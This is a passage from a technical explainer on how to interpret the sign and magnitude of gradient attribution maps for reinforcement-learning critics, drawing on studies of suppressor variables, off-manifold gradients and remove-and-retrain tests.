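The maps also helped Rosynski and colleagues find mistakes in their code. An early version of one Seaquest agent scored more than 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong. But on the maps, the gradients of its value stream were strong and chaotic, while those of its advantage stream looked normal. The researchers traced the problem to two errors in the value stream, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the step that merged the two streams. They could find these errors without knowing what a positive gradient meant, because the value stream's gradients had no visible relation to anything in the game.

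### The case for keeping the sign

Taking absolute values hides information too. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left maps of absolute gradients out of their comparison because such maps cannot distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. When they blacked out the pixels with the most negative attributions in an image of a digit, the network's score for the digit rose, which shows that evidence against an output does exist.

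But the methods they compared measure something different from a plain gradient. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a total of

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

An investor with extra money should put it into x₂, because each dollar there returns 10 dollars, compared with 1.05 in x₁. A local attribution consists of these slopes. Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. The first investment contributed 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000. A global attribution measures these contributions relative to a reference, here an investment of zero.

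A pixel gradient is a local attribution, whereas evidence for or against an output is a global one. The argument of Ancona and colleagues is therefore a good reason to keep the sign of a global attribution, but it doesn't make the sign of a plain gradient easier to interpret. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness is a simple global method, but it doesn't solve the contrast problem either. It compares the hazard with a black pixel instead of with the background, so it gives +0.2 for the dark hazard and −0.8 for the bright one.

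Even global methods can get the sign wrong. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly. More recent methods may do better. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces a method that improved most on its competitors in tests that used the sign.

Llorente and colleagues make a case for the sign of the plain gradient itself. With the notation used earlier for the gradient of channel c at row i and column j, their two maps are

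$$M^{+}_{ij}=\max_c\,\max(0,\,g_{ijc}),\qquad M^{-}_{ij}=\max_c\,\max(0,\,-g_{ijc}).$$

A pixel with gradients of +0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 scores 0.9 on the positive map and 0.6 on the negative one. "Active" maps keep a pixel only if brightening it would raise the predicted class's score more than any other class's. "Inactive" maps do the same for darkening.

The deletion test replaced pixels in test images, starting with those that a map ranked highest, and counted how often the classifier kept its original prediction. Black deletion turns each pixel black, which should hurt the prediction most if the pixel's gradient is positive, while white deletion turns it white, which should do so if the gradient is negative. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that predictions changed sooner, so the map was better at finding pixels that mattered.

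| Classifier and images | Black: absolute | Black: positive | Black: active | White: absolute | White: negative | White: inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Basic network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
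| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are photograph collections with ten classes each. The signed maps did better than the absolute map in every case. For black deletion, the positive map reduced the area by a quarter to a half. Taking the other classes into account brought little or no further improvement. This surprised Llorente and colleagues, who suspect that pure black and pure white are too extreme as replacements. In a different test, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also found that signed rankings did better than absolute ones in some networks.

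However, the deletion test suits signed maps. An absolute map mixes pixels that lower the score when they turn black with pixels that raise it, so their effects partly cancel. The positive map contains only pixels for which the gradient predicts a drop. The results show that the sign is often a good guide to how the score changes when pixels become much darker or lighter, although the definition of a gradient doesn't guarantee this.

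But a map can do well in this test without highlighting the object. Suppose a classifier's score for an object is (p − b)², where p is the object's brightness, 0.2, and b is the background's, 0.7. The gradient is −1.0 at the object and +1.0 at the background, so the positive map marks the background. Turning the background black lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.04, which is a good result for the map. Turning the object black instead raises the score to 0.49.

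### Raising V without helping the agent

Llorente and colleagues asked which pixels of a photograph to brighten or darken to make a classifier more confident. For an agent, the corresponding question is which pixels to brighten or darken to raise V. That question is narrower than whether an object is good for the agent.

Painting the dark buzzsaw lighter until it blends into the wall raises the critic's value estimate, V, by 0.25, but the saw still kills the character. The change doesn't improve the agent's real prospects and may even worsen them, because the actor shares most of its network with the critic and may no longer detect the saw. The positive gradient correctly describes how V responds to the paint. Researchers have to compare V for the level with and without the saw to learn whether the saw itself lowers V, and compare the reward the agent collects in each case to learn whether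 the saw is bad for the agent.

### When the sign depends on the numbers

*Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (Atkey and Perera, 2025) offers a way to find out which signs are robust. The method is a calculation much like backpropagation, but with signs in place of numbers. Each slope is +, −, 0 or ?, where ? means that the signs alone do not determine the answer. Multiplication works as usual, so − times − is +. Adding + and + gives +, but adding + and − gives ?, because the result depends on which is larger.

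Their example is a small program that scores a 3 by 3 grid of numbers, which they compare to an image filter:

$$\text{score}=x_5-(x_1+x_3+x_7+x_9)+x_4x_6-x_5x_2.$$

The cells are numbered row by row, so x₅ is the centre. For a grid with the rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 4) and (1, 7, 1), the score is 3 and the signs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}-&-&-\\+&?&+\\-&0&-\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four corners are negative because the program subtracts them. The bottom middle cell is 0 because the program ignores it. The centre raises the score through the first term and lowers it through the last, so its sign is undetermined. The ordinary derivative there is 1 − x₂, which is −1 for this grid, so a standard map would show the centre as negative. If x₂ were 0.5 instead of 2, the derivative would be +0.5 and the map would show the centre as positive. A definite sign in Atkey and Perera's grid, however, holds for any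 numbers with the same signs.

Atkey and Perera demonstrate this on small programs, not on neural networks. Most units in a network add positive and negative terms, so question marks would probably spread over much of an image. For example, the contrast detector's slope at the hazard is −2p + 2b, which is a negative term plus a positive one whenever both brightnesses are above zero. The sign-only calculation gives a question mark there and at the background.

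## Correlated features and what training leaves undetermined

A researcher can avoid the problem of contrast by attributing V to a hidden layer whose features detect whole objects. Hilton and colleagues did this for CoinRun, but some of the signs were still unexpected. Their best guess at the cause was collinearity. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the training data don't determine how much of a rise in V to attribute to each.

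### The coin and the wall

Suppose V ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that a critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Let c be 1 if a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for a long wall, and let V₀ be the estimate without either:

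$$V = V_0 + a\,c + b\,w.$$

If c = w in every training frame, this equals V₀ + (a + b)c. The training error then depends only on the sum a + b, and all four critics in this table fit the data equally well.

| a | b | Change in V, both in view | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

An attribution map of the second critic would show the wall as lowering the value, although no wall in training ever reduced the agent's expected reward. If the coin and the wall were in different places, the third critic would be right for an agent that goes to the coin wherever it is, since only the coin brings a reward. The fourth critic's output does not depend on the coin. Nothing in the training frames favours one of these critics over another.

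### Where gradient descent ends up

The choice between these critics therefore depends on how training proceeds. The squared error on a frame with both objects is (a + b − 2)², and its slope with respect to either weight is 2(a + b − 2). Every training step changes the two weights by the same amount, so a − b keeps its starting value. If both weights start at zero, they both end at 1. If they start at 2 and −2, they end at 3 and −1.

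Even when both weights start at zero, the equal split occurs only if the two detectors' outputs are the same size. If the wall detector outputs 3 when the coin detector outputs 1, the weights end at 0.2 for the coin and 0.6 for the wall, so the wall contributes 1.8 of the 2 points.

Adding a layer changes the result again. Suppose each weight is the product of two equal factors, and the products start at 0.01 for the coin and 0.0025 for the wall. Each product grows in proportion to its size, so with small steps the four-to-one ratio persists and the weights end at 1.6 and 0.4. In the single-layer model, the same starting weights would end up almost equal. A real critic has many layers, starts from random weights and learns its detectors while learning to combine them, so an equal split is not guaranteed.

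However, none of these small starting values leads to a negative weight. Collinearity permits a weight of −1 for the wall but does not push training toward it. A negative weight is more likely when it improves the predictions.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the disturbance:

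$$x_1 = s + d,\qquad x_2 = d,\qquad x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first, even though it contains none of the signal.

A critic could face the same situation in a game. A coin detector might respond to yellow, so that a yellowish background also raises its output, while a second feature responds only to the background. The best critic would subtract the second feature from the first. On a map, yellowish backgrounds would then seem to lower the predicted value, even if the agent does equally well in front of them. The contrast detector is similar, since it has to compare an object with a background that is neither good nor bad in itself. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that parts of an image's background that reflect the lighting could act as suppressors.

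*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as a case of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, here a yellow reading that can come from a coin or from the background. The background alone doesn't help predict whether a coin is present. But once the critic has a high yellow reading, a yellowish background makes a coin less likely, because the background already accounts for the reading.

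A suppressor's weight can be positive and large. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues classify two conditions from two channels, and only the first channel differs between the conditions on average. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination raises the correlation to 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's weight is positive because the noise in the two channels tends to go in opposite directions, so adding them cancels it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the sign of a weight does not show whether a channel is positively or negatively related to the target.

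Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general formula for a two-feature problem. The first feature is a signal of +1 or −1 plus noise, and the second is only noise. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

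$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\rho\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the weight on the uninformative feature is nearly the same size as the weight on the informative one, with the opposite sign. If the correlation is negative, the ratio becomes positive, although the uninformative feature is still unrelated to the target.

Wilming and colleagues then derived the scores that a range of attribution methods give for this classifier. The plain gradient gives the suppressor a non-zero score, as do integrated gradients, several methods based on Shapley values, and tests that remove or shuffle a feature. Methods that use the correlations in the training data as well as the trained model can give it a score of exactly zero. These results cover a linear problem with two features, and they leave non-linear networks to later work.

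Whether a non-zero score is an error depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which would make the suppressor's score an error. But tinting the background of a frame yellow would lower the critic's V, so the map is correct about V. It doesn't show that yellow backgrounds make the agent less likely to get the coin. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes a similar point about protected attributes such as gender. A high score for such an attribute may only mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from other inputs.

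### A remedy that answers a different question

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In their first example, x₂ has zero covariance with the output, which is the correct result if the aim is to locate the signal.

The same remedy doesn't help with the coin and the wall. c and w are identical in every training frame, so they have the same covariance with V whatever a and b are. All four critics in the table would get the same map, including the one that ignores the coin. Covariance shows which features accompany a high V in the data, but not which ones the critic relies on. It can also miss features that matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* gives an example with two such features, in which measures that consider one feature at a time score both as zero.

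### How much suppression matters in image networks

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested how much attributions in trained image networks depend on whether a feature is informative. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using one of three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, 50% of each did, so the watermark was uninformative and could act as a suppressor. The third set had no watermarks.

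The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark, because their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative. The attributions hardly reflected this reliance. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, not including the plain gradient, and took absolute values. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks that had never seen one in training.

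Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever stands out in an image. A strong patch on an uninformative object is therefore not good evidence that the network uses it as a suppressor. They discarded the signs, so their study provides little information about them. The result may also not hold for plain gradients, because some of the methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value, which favours bright areas. When they encoded dark pixels as high numbers instead, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, though one did so only for networks that had seen watermarks in training.

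### Directions that never occur in play

The coin and the wall are a small case of a much wider problem. If c always equals w, training frames never show what happens when one changes without the other. Any multiple of c − w can be added to V without changing its value on a single training frame:

$$\tilde V = V + \lambda\,(c - w).$$

With λ = 2, the weights 1 and 1 become 3 and −1. A CoinRun frame has 12,288 inputs, and most ways of changing them produce images that never occur in the game. Training leaves the gradient similarly undetermined along each of these directions.

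*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that decides on loans mainly by gender, with a weight of 0.9, and slightly by income, with a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every real applicant. But the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender seems not to matter.

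Their theorems extend this to non-linear models and curved sets of data, assuming that the data lie on a smooth surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Any smooth function on the surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. So for any model and any target map, there is a second model with the same output on all the data and a gradient map close to the target. If the surface has d dimensions, the input space has D, and all slopes are scaled to lie between −0.5 and +0.5, the mean squared difference between this gradient map and the target is at most d/D. If 100 dimensions were enough for CoinRun frames, the bound would be 100/12,288, or about 0.8%.

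The theorem applies to a model with a single output and doesn't need a softmax, so it applies to V directly. The smooth surface is an idealization for a game, because the number of possible frames is finite. Having finitely many frames leaves the gradient even less constrained, since values at separate points never determine a slope.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Anders and colleagues did train image classifiers to produce a false map showing the number 42, but only with a training objective that explicitly rewarded that map. The classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and their maps closely resembled the target on test images too.

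### What ordinary training does with unused directions

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyze networks that nobody has manipulated. The networks have one hidden layer and a single output, and all training data are assumed to lie on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of the weights at right angles to the surface keeps its random starting value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) also finds that the data play no role in optimizing this part.

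These leftover weights produce large gradients. If ℓ of the D input directions are unused and k of the m hidden units are active, then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}.$$

This is about 0.35 when half the units are active and half the directions are unused. Smaller starting weights, or a strong enough penalty on large weights, make the network less sensitive to changes in the unused directions.

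Melamed and colleagues assume a classification loss and train only the first layer. Their argument about frozen weights also works for a critic's squared error, because each update is still a multiple of the inputs. It is harder to apply to a convolutional network. A first-layer filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, as in the network of Hilton and colleagues, has only 147 weights and processes patches from all over the frame, so few of its directions may be completely unused. But later layers combine detected objects, and a direction such as "coin without wall" can still be missing from the data at that level.

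Measurements on image classifiers suggest that gradients are partly random and partly meaningful. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated handwritten digits from 10 underlying variables, so they knew the data manifold exactly. They split the gradient of a classifier with over 99% accuracy into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold was often readable. For an image of a 3, for example, it was negative in the regions that would complete an 8. The perpendicular part consisted of seemingly unrelated positive and negative spots.

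In all six of their datasets, more of the gradient lay along the manifold than expected by chance, but less than for three methods derived from the gradient, including SmoothGrad. They also showed that a network can generalize well even if its gradients don't follow the manifold. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small harmful changes to its input, brought the gradients closer to the manifold.

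A gradient can also highlight places where an object might have been. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested this with images that contained a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, placed at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, because in other training images the digit was in the opposite half. The paper also proved that this happens for very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task. If the same happens in a critic, a map could show colour on an empty part of the frame where coins often appear.

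Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient along the data manifold. This makes the maps less noisy and much harder to manipulate, although estimating the manifold for one set of small photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. In the coin and wall example, this method turns every pair of weights in the table into 1 and 1. It removes the arbitrary part of the map, but that part determines V when the coin and the wall no longer appear together, so a researcher needs it to predict how the critic behaves in unfamiliar levels.

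### Why a result about softmax does not carry over to V

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a different kind of freedom in classifiers. A classifier computes a score fᵢ for each class, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so no probability changes. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. This holds for every possible image and requires no assumption about the data.

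A critic has no softmax, so adding g to its output V generally changes the fit unless g is zero on the training frames. If R is the return that V should match, the squared error changes from (V − R)² to (V + g − R)². Training therefore leaves the slopes of V undetermined only in the more limited sense that Anders and colleagues describe. A second argument from Srinivas and Fleuret does apply to V, because it relies only on a tiny, rapid ripple like the one added earlier to the hazard detector.

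The softmax result does apply to the actor, which also uses a softmax to convert action scores into probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that training a network twice could produce the same outputs and the same gradients after the softmax, but very different gradients before it. Someone comparing maps of the actor and the critic should therefore map an action's probability or the difference between two actions' scores, because g cancels out of both.

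Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why classifiers' gradient maps often look sensible if they could look like anything. They suggest the scores happen to capture how likely an image is within each class. Training that strengthened this property made the maps clearer but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Their account relies on the link between softmax scores and probabilities, so it doesn't explain why maps of V should look sensible.

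### Frames that separate the features

To find out how a trained critic weighs the coin and the wall, a researcher needs frames that show only one of them. Four versions of a scene are enough: neither object, only the coin, only the wall, and both. The change in V from the empty scene to the coin-only scene gives a, and the change from the empty scene to the wall-only scene gives b. The version with both objects is necessary because a neural network may not add the two effects. For example, a critic might respond only to a coin next to a wall, so a and b would both be zero, but V would rise by 2 points when both objects appear.

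Having the game draw these scenes is better than erasing objects from a finished image, because erasing can leave traces that also affect V. Langosco and colleagues separated the two features by moving the coin.

Showing such frames to a finished critic measures its weights but doesn't correct them. Correcting them requires including the frames in training, and a few may not be enough. Suppose one in 1,000 end-of-level frames shows the coin without the wall, and the right increase is still 2 points. The critic with weights of 3 and −1 is wrong by 1 point on that frame, which adds only 0.001 to its average squared error. The ordinary variation in returns could easily hide an error this small.

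Training several critics on the same levels from different random starting weights can show which weights the data determined. If all the critics respond similarly to a coin without a wall, the training data or the network's design probably favours that response. If their responses vary widely, the coin's colour on any one critic's map depends partly on that critic's random starting weights.

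## Absolute magnitude as a substitute

The sign of a pixel gradient can flip with the background, so many researchers discard it and map only the gradient's absolute size. The dark and bright hazards in the contrast example had gradients of +1.0 and −1.0, so both appear as 1.0 on a magnitude map. An enemy that walks from a light part of the background to a dark one no longer changes colour on the map, although it fades briefly when its brightness matches the background, because the gradient there is zero.

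*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) reviews how earlier methods for image classifiers treat negative gradients. Guided backpropagation removes them because they are thought to come from parts of the network that are inactive for the class in question. Smilkov and colleagues think the right treatment depends on the images. Huang and Liu count a strong negative gradient as evidence of importance, just like a strong positive one.

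The magnitude at a pixel is how much V changes per unit change in the pixel's intensity, for tiny changes in either direction. It can't distinguish a coin that raises V from a buzzsaw that lowers it. It is also a poor guide to how much of V depends on an object, for several reasons unrelated to the sign.

### Saturation

Let s be the strength of the evidence for a coin in the image, and suppose

$$V = 1-e^{-3s},\qquad \frac{dV}{ds}=3e^{-3s}.$$

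V rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.

| s | Gradient | Fall in V if the coin is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.998 |

At s = 1, nearly all of V depends on the coin, but the gradient is only 0.15. A faint coin with s = 0.1 has a gradient about 15 times as large, although removing it would lower V by only about a quarter as much. Ranking these coins by gradient therefore reverses their order by effect on V. A critic that detects a coin with high confidence may have a weaker patch on its map than a critic that detects it with low confidence.

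Averaging over noisy copies of the image hardly helps. With noise of 0.1 added to s, the average gradient at s = 1 rises only from 0.15 to 0.16, because all the copies lie on the flat part of the curve. Integrated gradients addresses the problem by also including gradients from the steep part.

### Noise that averaging can't remove

Suppose the gradient at a pixel is a steady slope μ plus random noise ε with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If a researcher averages the signed gradients over many noisy copies of the image, the noise cancels and μ remains. Absolute values can't cancel. If the noise is Gaussian and μ is zero,

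$$\mathbb E\,|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

Adding more copies only brings the average closer to 0.80σ. The table shows the results for a very large number of copies with σ = 1.

| Steady slope μ | Signed average | Average magnitude | Average square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 | 5 | 1 |

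A pixel with a real slope of 0.5 looks only about 12% stronger than a pixel with no steady slope. The same problem arises when a researcher blurs a map of magnitudes, because taking absolute values before blurring stops noise from cancelling as well as outlines. Choosing the largest magnitude among three colour channels raises the noise floor further, to about 1.33σ if the noise in the channels is independent.

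The floor may also be uneven because of how the network shrinks the image. Suppose the first layer has 3 by 3 filters that move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Away from the borders, a quarter of the pixels lie under four filter positions, half under two and a quarter under one. If each position contributes independent noise of the same size, the noise is twice as strong at pixels with four positions as at those with one. This would put a regular grid on the map that has nothing to do with the scene. Max-pooling adds irregular gaps to the pattern.

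### Area

Summing the magnitudes over an object favours large objects. A wall of 200 pixels at 0.1 each totals 20, while a coin of 12 pixels at 0.5 each totals 6, even though the coin has the larger mean.

The sum measures how much V can change if every pixel in an object may change by a fixed amount, in whichever direction has more effect. If that amount is 0.01, altering the wall can move V by up to 0.20 and altering the coin can move it by up to 0.06. The mean measures the effect per pixel. A third option is to limit the combined size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest possible effect is then proportional to 0.1 × √200 = 1.41 for the wall and 0.5 × √12 = 1.73 for the coin, so the coin ranks slightly higher. None of these numbers is the change in V that would result from removing the object.

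Summing magnitudes also adds up the noise. Suppose a patch of 200 background pixels has no steady slope, only noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average magnitude per pixel is then about 0.04, so the patch scores about 8, which is more than the coin scores.

Methods that learn a map also have to deal with how much of the image is marked. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues train a separate network to mark the pixels behind each of an agent's actions. The network could do well by marking the whole image, so they penalize the marked area and set a target size for it.

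### Units

Rescaling a game's rewards rescales the critic's gradients without changing the best way to play, so a raw gradient of 0.5 in one agent and 1.0 in another is not evidence that the second agent depends more on the coin. Even gradients from two stages of one training run may not be comparable if the algorithm keeps rescaling the rewards, as in the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues.

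One remedy is to divide each agent's gradients by the standard deviation of its V over a fixed set of frames. If V has a standard deviation of 2, a slope of 0.5 becomes 0.25 standard deviations per unit of brightness. This keeps differences in gradient size between frames, which dividing each map by its own maximum would remove. Comparing an actor with a critic requires a similar step, because the gradient of an action's probability has no reward units.

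### Remove the pixels and retrain

The best-known test of whether large magnitudes mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new classifiers from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

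Retraining separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

The table gives the percent accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels, averaged over five training runs. Lower accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

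| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Simple edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient, signed | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad, signed average | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad (variance over noisy copies) | 9.2 | 15.7 |

When pixels were ranked by signed gradient, the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking, a result people often cite against gradient maps in general. The pixels with the most negative gradients came last in this ranking and stayed in the image. If many of them lie on the object, part of the object stays too. Squaring the gradients before ranking gives the same order as taking absolute values, and with this change alone, the plain gradient did slightly better than random.

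The much larger improvement came from squaring the gradients and then averaging them over 15 noisy copies of the image. Hooker and colleagues note that this average is almost the same as the variance when the average gradient is small, as it was in many of their images. Variance contains no information about the steady slope, as the table of noise shows, so the two most successful rankings seem to reflect mainly how strongly the gradient fluctuates at a pixel. If the fluctuations are stronger on objects than on backgrounds, they are a useful signal and not just a floor. Hooker and colleagues left it to future work to explain why these rankings succeeded.

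The test itself may explain part of this result. They observed that the two successful rankings removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. When the removed pixels are scattered, a new classifier can reconstruct them from their neighbours, even if every one of them mattered to the original classifier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results on CIFAR-10 to the level of two methods with naturally smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a later variant. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), several studies have also identified filling the gaps with one fixed colour as a weakness.

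### Guided AbsoluteGrad

Huang and Liu's method uses magnitude and fluctuation together. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient gᵢ for each copy, and averages the absolute values. It then multiplies the result at each pixel by a weight G that depends on the variance of the gradient there:

$$M = G\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|,\qquad
G=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the variance is at or above the } p\text{th percentile}\\ \text{variance} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

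In Huang and Liu's examples, p is 85, so the 15% of pixels with the most variable gradients keep their full magnitude. They added the weight because taking absolute values also amplifies pixels that don't belong to the object. They assume that the gradient varies most at important pixels.

The contrast detector is a counterexample. With noise of 0.1 on both the dark hazard and its background, the hazard's gradient stays close to +1.0, with a variance of 0.08. A pixel with the tiny ripple described earlier hardly affects V, but its gradient varies between −2 and +2, with a variance of 2. If the cut-off lies between these variances, the ripple pixel scores about 1.27 and the hazard about 0.08.

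Huang and Liu compared the method with seven other gradient-based methods on everyday photographs, skin images and pictures of places, and report that it did best on both their own measure and established ones. Their measure restores pixels to a blank image in stages, starting with the highest-ranked. At each stage it multiplies the classifier's confidence by the restored pixels' share of the map's total, and it then averages these products. This favors concentrated maps. For a map with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the top two pixels hold 70% of the total. Squaring the values raises this to 83%, which improves the score even though the pixel order and the restored images stay the same. A method that shrinks the values outside its top 15% therefore has an advantage on this measure, whether or not it has found the right pixels.

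### The largest gradients against the smallest

ROAR compares a ranking with chance. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* instead tests whether pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. Its test, DiffROAR, trains one new classifier on images that keep only the k% of pixels with the largest magnitudes and another on images that keep only the k% with the smallest:

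$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the ranking is backwards.

The score was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but no better than chance on small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, large convolutional networks had negative scores whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognizing the class than those with the smallest.

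Adversarially trained networks did far better. The simple ones had positive scores at every k below 100%, and training against larger changes raised those scores further. On the house numbers, adversarially trained networks beat ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points at k = 10%. Three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 on CIFAR-10 at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

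Keeping the sign sometimes helped. The signed ranking multiplied each gradient by the sign of the pixel's value, which can be negative because of how the software encodes images. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it did better than the magnitude ranking when k was below 50%. On the clothing pictures, it did no better than chance. Adversarially trained networks also did better than ordinary ones with signed rankings. Dropping the sign helped slightly in ROAR but hurt in one case in DiffROAR, so these results don't support a general rule that magnitude is more accurate.

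The researchers also looked for causes. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them, so the random starting weights probably explain little of the problem in these networks. A more likely cause was the gradients' tendency to highlight places where the informative object appears in other images. When the researchers always put the digit in the top half of the image, ordinary networks' gradients marked the digit and not the uninformative half. But the maps did not show that these networks had also come to depend on the digit's position. Their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to guessing, when the digit appeared in the bottom half.

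Both tests assume that a newly trained network learns much the same features as the original. This assumption is harder to defend for an agent. An agent retrained on masked frames would play differently, and V depends on how the agent plays, so the new critic would estimate a different quantity. A fairer test would keep the actor fixed and retrain only the critic, using masked copies of recorded frames and the returns that followed them.

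### Agents trained on their own maps

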